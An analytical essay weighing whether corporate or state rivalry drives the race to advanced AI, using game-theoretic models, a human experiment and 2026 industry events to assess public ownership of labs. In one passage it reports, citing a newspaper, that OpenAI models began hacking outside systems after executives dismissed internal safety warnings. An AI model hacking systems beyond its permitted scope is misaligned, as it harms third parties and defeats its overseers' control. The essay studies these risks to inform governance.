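# Do Companies or Governments Drive the AI Race?

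## What the question asks and why ownership depends on it

Officials, company executives and safety researchers often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a race. The main worry is safety, because a developer that fears losing may test its systems less, release them sooner, or keep developing something it does not know how to control. In its charter, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expresses concern that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

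People agree much less about who drives the race. Some blame companies, which compete for customers, investors and staff. Others blame governments, especially those of the United States and China, which want military and economic power. Each contest may also feed the other. The answer affects the case for public ownership of AI developers, which several writers and at least one company head proposed in 2026. If the pressure comes mainly from competition between companies, a government that owned them all could remove it. But public ownership would not remove pressure that comes from governments, and might add to it.

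### Races and ordinary competition

A race is a contest in which arriving first is worth so much that each side moves faster and takes more risk than it would if the others held back. Much competition isn't a race in this sense. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why companies in most industries have their own reasons to make safe products. Buyers who can judge safety pay more for it, and an unsafe product damages its maker's reputation and leads to lawsuits and stricter regulation. A carmaker that skips brake tests to launch a month early gains a month of sales but risks all of these consequences.

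The balance shifts when the first company gains a lasting advantage, for instance by locking in customers or securing scarce chips and researchers. It shifts further when buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, or when the product harms people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues think AI fits this description fairly well, but they treat the first-mover advantage as an assumption. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to settle, and some economists think latecomers more often have the advantage.

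People disagree about whether a race also needs a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that it does, and remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. Their finishing line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A racer would reach it through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, there is probably no such line, because if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

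Askell and colleagues also allow for a looser kind of race, a perpetual one to stay ahead of competitors, with no endpoint. This notion is more useful for describing AI companies, since a lead of a few months can bring in revenue and staff without deciding a permanent winner. But the stakes are lower in a perpetual race, because a competitor that can catch up later has less reason to gamble now.

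A race can also start from a mistaken belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as resting on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A government may act on the last belief even if it is false. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that something like this is happening, since much of the American debate takes a race for granted while China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

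### Companies and governments

Company rivalry is competition among AI developers for customers, investors, staff and technical leadership. State rivalry is competition among governments for military power, economic power or prestige. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the two separately, as a corporate race and a military one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts "AI developers or state-like actors" under a single heading. This is convenient for ranking risks but doesn't help find their causes.

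Company rivalry and state rivalry differ in what the rivals are competing for, whatever their nationalities. A Chinese developer whose free model wins a customer from an American company is competing as a company, even though the rivalry crosses a border. If the US government wants American models ahead because it fears what the Chinese military could do with better ones, that is state rivalry, though it involves the same two countries and perhaps the same model. The two kinds can also mix. In the role-playing exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players sometimes raced as companies, sometimes as companies backed by a state, and in a large minority of games directly as states.

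As of December 2026, the leading frontier labs, which build the most capable models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have American owners or headquarters. Meta and SpaceX's AI division compete with them in the United States. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American labs were six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Among governments, the United States and China matter most. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the two in which private labs increasingly rival states in power and reach.

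### Three tests for a main cause

Calling one rivalry the main cause of the race can mean at least three things, and each suggests its own test.

In the removal test, we imagine one rivalry gone and consider how much speed and risk would remain. This test is the closest to policy, because a policy could remove a rivalry. It is also the hardest to run, because nobody has seen frontier AI develop without rivalry between companies or without rivalry between governments. Earlier state-run weapons programmes are a partial substitute, because they show how hard governments pushed when private firms had little or no part in the contest.

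An easier test is who pays for the work and who tells the developers what to build. Governments did both for nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI, a contrast that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The test points to companies in the United States, but the result is less clear in China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a Chinese government that steers private developers through procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power, but still depends on their commercial energy. The test also doesn't cover ways a government can speed up a race without paying for it, such as waiving rules or easing permits so that its companies stay ahead of a foreign rival.

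Students of arms races have long used the response test, which identifies whose moves an actor reacts to. In an essay that the Federation of American Scientists (1987) reprinted, Samuel Huntington reserved the term "arms race" for cases in which two states' military preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated". Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, thought the label misleading in some ways but reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union, because each had named the other its principal adversary and followed the other's weapons programmes almost desperately.

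*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some idea of how such reactions work. Pairs of people played a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, worth one step forward, or Unsafe development, worth a step and a half and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players' caution did not differ significantly between games where that risk could reach 90 percent and games where it was capped at 60, although the researchers had expected more caution under the higher cap. The opponent's last move mattered more. When a player was level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an Unsafe reply. Players who had fallen behind also took more risk, though this effect was statistically significant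 in only some of the models.

These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from exploratory analysis done after the preregistered predictions had failed. Each player also had only one opponent, whereas a frontier lab has rivals at home and abroad. The test can separate the two only when they move at different times, such as when a lab brings a launch forward after a domestic rival's announcement in a month when nothing happened in China. Executives' statements about their rivals are weaker evidence. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the rhetoric of a race from the real shifts in strategy that it partly reflected.

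### Why shares of blame may not add up

Even perfect information might not yield a single answer to how much of the race is the companies' fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk on some scale depends on which rivalries are present:

| Rivalries present | Risk |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| State rivalry alone | 35 |
| Company rivalry alone | 30 |
| Neither | 10 |

Start with both and remove company rivalry. Risk falls from 60 to 35, a cut of 25 points. Now do it in the other order. Removing state rivalry takes risk from 60 to 30, and removing company rivalry after that takes it from 30 to 10, a cut of only 20. The same rivalry is worth 25 points or 20 depending on when it goes. (State rivalry is worth 30 if it goes first and 25 if it goes second.)

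The gap comes from interaction. On its own, company rivalry adds 20 points to the base of 10 and state rivalry adds 25, for a total of 45 added points. Together they add 50. The extra 5 points exist only because both are present, so there is no factual basis for assigning them to one side. Splitting them evenly gives company rivalry 22.5 points and state rivalry 27.5, but that split is only a bookkeeping rule. The problem would be worse if either rivalry alone were enough to produce a risk of 60. Removing just one would then change nothing, and a careless reader of the removal test would conclude that neither was to blame.

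When deciding about ownership, we usually know the order. A government that takes over its labs does so while state rivalry continues, so the relevant figure in the example is 25. That figure assumes the rivalry stays equally strong.

### Forms of public ownership

Public ownership covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the owner, which is a government or a body acting for the public.

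At the mild end of state ownership, the government holds a minority share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated a five percent holding in the leading AI companies for American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). The United States already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A small stake gives the public some of the profit and leaves the companies competing as before.

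A nationalised company belongs wholly or mainly to the state. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies if investors abandon them, with research run like the national laboratories and computing run like a water or power utility. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. Nationalisation does not by itself end the race within a country, because two state-owned labs with separate budgets and ambitious directors could keep competing.

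A single national project goes further by replacing a country's competing frontier labs with one state-run or state-directed programme. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. A government might largely achieve this without buying any labs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that if a state project monopolised the necessary computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model.

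In an international project, several governments share the work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. This would end rivalry among the members but leave China outside. A commentary from LawAI describes a joint US–China laboratory that would build one base model, tune a version for each country, and split the computing power for running them about equally.

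One participant in a discussion of *Soft nationalization* observed that owning a lab is different from controlling it. The Cairo Review describes escalating steps of government control that come before any transfer of shares, from mandatory reporting to government permission for risky releases to classified development inside private firms. A government that has taken the later steps may have more say over a lab's pace than one that owns five percent of its stock.

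### The displacement claim

Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to replace "corporate competition" with scientific cooperation, and so to end the rival training runs that each company now stages to impress investors. Chinese developers come into their essay as suppliers of free models, and the Chinese government's likely reaction does not come into it. The displacement claim starts from that gap. It holds that public ownership ends company rivalry only for state rivalry to take its place, an idea that Marxist writers on imperialism worked out in an earlier form more than a century ago. Applied to a single national project, it has five premises:

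1. The project ends the rivalry among a country's own labs.
2. Other governments see a state project as a greater threat than they saw the private labs.
3. They respond by speeding up or centralising their own AI development.
4. The first government answers with more speed of its own, or at least cannot slow down.
5. The new pressure on safety is as strong as the pressure that the project removed.

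Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts most of the first premise but cautions that teams inside one project may race each other. It adds that regulation might reduce rivalry among private labs without merging them, which would make the main benefit of a single project smaller than it looks.

The second premise has some support. According to The Cairo Review, the United States and China each tend to take the other's tightening grip on its labs as proof of militarisation, and Chinese analysts cite the engineers whom Anthropic placed inside the US National Security Agency. But this evidence also weakens the claim. If Beijing already regards American labs as arms of the state, formal ownership would do little to change that belief and might cause little extra alarm.

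Forethought is torn over the third and fourth premises. Its best guess is that centralising would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal American models, and that pausing would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. But pooling the computing power of several companies could also lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can wait without falling behind. If China lacked the chips to respond, the third premise would be false.

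The claim then depends on the fifth premise, which is about size. In the invented example, a national project cuts risk from 60 to 35 if other governments do nothing. If they respond, the risk rises again, and the claim holds in full only if it returns to 60. A rise to 45 would mean partial displacement, and the project would still have made the race safer. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, come close to making the full claim. They list "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of leaving AI to private companies and "arms race" among those of a US national project. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases, and the danger of war as higher under the national project. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, and their scale of low, mid and high is too coarse to show whether the arms race would put more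 pressure on safety than corporate racing.

It is also unclear whether state ownership leads to a race between states or results from one. In the simulation games, states often had to nationalise companies to compete directly with each other, because the companies held the research lead. Finding state ownership and a race between states together would therefore not show that the ownership came first.

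## How the number of rivals and their hostility affect safety

The displacement claim compares a race among several companies with a race between a few governments that may be more hostile to each other. A mathematical model can show how the number of rivals trades off against their hostility, though it can't measure how dangerous either race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the later theory starts from it.

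### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum m. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

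A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

The maximum m measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If m is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If m is close to 0, a small cut in safety can win the race, and every team ends up taking no precautions.

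In the model, enmity covers anything a team loses by coming second, so a winner-takes-all market can produce high enmity between companies that bear each other no ill will. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge has the same effect on safety as lower enmity because it narrows the gap between the winner's outcome and the losers'. If enmity (e) is 1 and the winner gives half its profits to causes that every team values as much as its own success, the teams behave as if e were 0.5.

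### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows the capability of every other, and that the strongest team leads the next by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

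s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can afford a safety of D/e, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1. If it tries to be any safer, the second team undercuts it.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so the leader can go no higher than 0.2.

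To get the overall risk, we average over the leads that chance could produce. With n capabilities spread evenly between 0 and m, the probability that the lead exceeds some value x is (1 − x/m)^n. Averaging the leader's safety over these leads, for an enmity no greater than m, gives

risk = 1 − [m / (e(n + 1))] × [1 − (1 − e/m)^(n + 1)].

This is the paper's formula with its terms regrouped. Enmity (e) and m appear in it only as the ratio e/m, so halving enmity reduces risk exactly as much as doubling m.

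The number of teams matters because the leader's lead over the next team tends to shrink as teams are added. With n teams, the average lead is m/(n + 1), where m is the range. That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

### Five companies or two state projects

Setting m = 1, the formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
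| Two | 27% | 42% | 67% |
| Three | 37% | 53% | 75% |
| Five | 51% | 67% | 83% |

Nobody has measured enmity between real developers, so the model's risk figures are useful only for comparison. With five companies at an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent. If two governments merge them into two state projects and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to 42 percent. If enmity instead rises to the model's maximum, the risk returns to 67 percent, cancelling the gain from having fewer rivals.

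In this example, the two projects are safer than the five companies were unless the enmity between them is at its maximum, which cancels the gain. Much less enmity is enough to cancel it if the companies were only mild rivals. Five companies at an enmity of 0.3 run a 51 percent risk, and two state projects exceed that once the enmity between them passes about 0.65. The displacement claim therefore depends mainly on how much more the governments fear each other's victory than the companies did.

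Merging companies could also change the size of the leads. The model leaves this out because it draws every team's capability from the same range, however many companies the team has absorbed. A single national project that pooled several companies' chips and researchers might pull well ahead. A lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety at an enmity of 0.5, but leaves a 50 percent risk at an enmity of 1.

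Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more rivals mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Consolidation helps in some of the settings they study, but a state project may not resemble those settings, because a government can add money to the pool. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in the model, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this contest for the prize from other reasons a lab might hurry, such as impatience.

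### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know less, and concluded that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for the same three examples, again with m = 1:

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 72% | 56% | 67% |
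| Every team's | 67% | 42% | 67% |

When no team knows any capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is x × s × e/m. The expected loss is x/n, from the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = m/(en). With two teams, m = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, s is 1, so both teams take full precautions. With slightly more enmity, they would cut safety.

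Knowledge about capabilities does harm when a team learns from it that it is at risk of losing the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes such risks if a rival is close behind.

Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous. In the first two columns of the table, teams that know everyone's capability run less risk than teams that know only their own. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that danger keeps increasing as teams learn more, though the body of the paper includes this exception.

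An exception to the rule that fewer rivals are safer arises when teams know only their own capability and m is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. At m = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, risk is about 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The exception matters little in practice because it occurs only where risk is already low.

The result on information concerns knowing rivals' capabilities before making a single choice, so it is not an argument against monitoring an agreement to slow down, which reveals what rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. Once the danger is high enough compared with the profits, each firm would like to stop if the other did. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go past a certain point, because a firm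 that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes. But when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can backfire by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first.

### What the precipice model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes teams but no governments, so it cannot represent a state pressing its companies to hurry or companies using a foreign threat to win favours from the state.

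The model also assumes the same level of enmity between every pair of teams, a simplification that the paper mentions. An American lab might not mind much if another American lab won, but mind a great deal if a Chinese lab did. Merging the American labs would then remove the mildest rivalries and leave the most hostile one, so the average enmity in the race would rise even though no government had changed its attitude.

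Finally, the model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, one team wins, and nobody catches up later. A perpetual race would have lower stakes, which would correspond to lower enmity. In the model, cutting safety changes who builds the AI but not when it arrives, so a race can become riskier but not faster. The model also assumes that full precautions remove all risk, so a team without rivals would be perfectly safe. That assumption understates the risk of a monopoly, since a lone state project could still make mistakes.

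### Safety as a habit that spreads

The teams in that model work out their best choice in advance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed instead that developers copy whoever is doing well. In their simulated population, some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move. An unsafe developer moves faster by a factor f but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings.

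When the prize for finishing first is far larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the risk that an unsafe developer loses its winnings to a setback. If everyone is unsafe, they all finish f times as fast, so developers as a group are better off safe when f(1 − p) is less than 1. With f = 1.5, that means p must be above 0.33. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, which helps unsafe behaviour spread. Safe behaviour therefore wins out only when 3f(1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p above 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, developers end up unsafe although all of them would do better if all were safe.

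With five teams in each race instead of two, this range widens to between 0.33 and 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Han and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more rivals make safety harder to sustain. Han and colleagues don't address hostility, because a loser in their model only misses the prize.

The result depends on the finish being near. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, safe strategies do much better. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which more risk-taking would improve welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to the public.

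Safety can depend as much on which developers compete with each other as on how many there are. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) played the game on networks in which each developer raced only against its neighbours. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had very many neighbours and most had few, but little changed when all had the same number. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence the whole field through a small number of well-connected developers.

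### People in a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han adapted the game for the experiment with human pairs described in the previous section. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, while a single round earned a player at most 2.4. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. Its probability was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

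| Maximum setback risk | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as Safe, as in Han and colleagues' example. Their thresholds, which fit this short game only roughly, would predict unsafe play at the two lower risks and safe play at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model for the experiment, and its predictions are more extreme. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main version predicts Unsafe shares of 99, 98 and 2 percent, from the lowest risk to the highest. The share did not fall as sharply among people. The model comes close to their behaviour only when its players have a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often change strategy at random.

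The modest drop between the 10 percent group and the others is also hard to interpret, because the researchers added that group later and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups.

The data don't fully support the paper's title, which presents falling behind as the driver of unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first choice, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate suggests that leaders took slightly more risk. Pham and colleagues also report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, though this is partly because Unsafe moves are faster.

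The rules may explain some of the effect of falling behind. Losers never face the setback, so a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for its higher payoffs at little risk. A real lab that trails its rivals has no such protection if its product fails.

The experiment gave each player only one rival, so it cannot show whether fewer rivals would make people more careful. Pham and colleagues ran the game with three to five players, using AI models instead of people. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. The effect of a player's position in the race also depended on the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead, but when the prompt gave it a risk-tolerant character, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Such players may not understand the race well. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B,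 a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time.

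## Rivalry among AI companies

In the models so far, a single number represents the harm from losing. When a real AI company falls behind, customers switch to a better AI model, investors value the company less, and researchers leave for the new leader. These losses can make one company less careful after another company's launch.

### From a rival's launch to shorter tests

When a rival releases a clearly better model, some of a company's customers switch, and its investors worry about far more than the lost sales because they have paid for future leadership. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. Its leaked prospectus had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution"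 crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Such valuations are hard to justify for a company that expects to come third. Staff are also expensive to replace. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites a pay package of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one AI specialist away from Apple.

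The company now wants to release its next model sooner. The same chips serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research, so using more of them for training leaves fewer for the other two. Testing is especially vulnerable to being cut short because much of it comes last, when the model already works and each extra week delays the launch.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, down from months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which may be partly true, since a shorter test can be as good as a longer one.

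In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new version let OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause has some logic, because one company's safeguards achieve less once the same danger is available elsewhere. But a clause like this also gives the least careful developer some influence over the rules of companies that adopt it, and two such companies could keep lowering their requirements in response to each other.

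The main case from 2026 is harder to interpret. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That fits the last step of the sequence, but it doesn't show that a rival's launch was the reason, since executives with no competitors can also ignore their safety staff. On the day the report appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", so a company can apparently avoid some investor pressure if it chooses to.

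In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They did not say whether companies or countries face more pressure.

### The prize and the hazard externality

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of how much faster labs develop AI when they compete. His *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

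A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps some basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish at the same time wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

The danger grows with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. In the main version of the model, delay makes the takeoff safer because researchers know more about controlling each new capability when it arrives. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month." He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when risks are small. The value is high when labs are moving fast and shrinks as they slow down.

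A lab delays another month only if the value of the month exceeds what the lab gives up. With three labs, each one that waits a month loses 0.25 percent because a later payoff is worth less and 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. But one lab's delay makes only its own AI safer, and that AI accounts for a third of the total danger. The value of a month, counted across all three labs, must therefore reach three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before a lab slows down on its own.

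The other two-thirds is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that it leaves out of its decision. Gan writes the threshold for a racing lab as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Under a common rule, which sets one pace for every lab, the threshold is only r, or 0.25 percent. The prize goes to one of the labs whatever the common pace, so it gives them no joint reason to hurry, and together they bear all the danger that the model counts.

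These are the results for three labs:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the prize contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Removing the prize contest first eliminates 63 of those points, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the difference. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then explains only 39 percent of the difference. The contest's average share over both orders is 65 percent.

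The order matters so much because the hazard externality multiplies every private reason to hurry, including the prize. The same difficulty arose in the invented example of company and state rivalry, but here both forces are part of company rivalry. A single owner of all three labs would have neither reason to race, as long as nobody outside threatened to win, because it would collect the prize whichever lab came first and would bear the danger from all of them.

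### What the percentages rest on

The 18 months and the 75 percent are illustrative inputs that nobody has measured. Gan took them from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026.

The contest's apparent importance depends largely on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. Gan calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At that speed, the value of a month is 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points, and the model assigns the remaining 7.5 to the prize. Any reason for speed that the model omits, such as pressure from Washington, would therefore appear in the results as competition for the prize. Because the model does not include governments, the 91 percent share attributed to the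 prize cannot show whether companies or governments drive the race.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the difference if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality would push labs past the assumed pace even without a prize.

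The common rule in the table is also extreme, because it cuts capability research almost to nothing. Progress continues mainly because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the best version would spend 7.7 percent of computing power on capability research. The takeoff would then last 30 months, with a risk of 47 percent. Most of the benefit in the model comes from a delay of several years, which companies and voters may not accept.

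### More labs, fewer labs and one careful lab

In the model, when there are two labs, each devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four labs, each devotes 95 percent, the most the model allows, the takeoff shortens to about 15 months and the risk rises to 81 percent. An additional lab gives each of the others one more rival to win the prize from, and reduces the share of the total danger that each lab counts as its own.

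These figures assume that a given speed is equally dangerous however many labs there are, so adding labs changes only their incentives. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, up to five labs. Armstrong and colleagues also found that fewer rivals are usually safer. So did Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although firms in their model divide a fixed pool of resources, while those in Gan's each have their own chips. Agreement among models with such different assumptions is some reason to trust the direction of the effect, but not its size.

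If only one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule and almost stops capability research, the other two cut their own research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Under a milder restriction, a single lab achieves a slightly larger share of the benefit, about 30 percent. If it limits itself to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, while the same limit on all three labs would bring it to 52 percent.

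In the model, slowing down has some effect even if only one lab does it, but that lab gives up most of its chance at the prize. Even if all three labs promised to slow down, each would gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold.

Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier. Because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research created, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open releases fall short. Labs publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

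### Whether labs could slow down together

The labs in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it, so they can't use the most obvious way to sustain restraint, which is to slow down, watch the rival, and speed up again if it cheats. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and, unlike the firms in their *Racing to Ruin*, can resume after a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. While the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits.

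The outcome depends on how large that risk is. When it's low, both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone, but lasting joint restraint is not. When it's high, racing isn't an equilibrium, and firms that care only about profit keep the frontier close to what they can make safe. In between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

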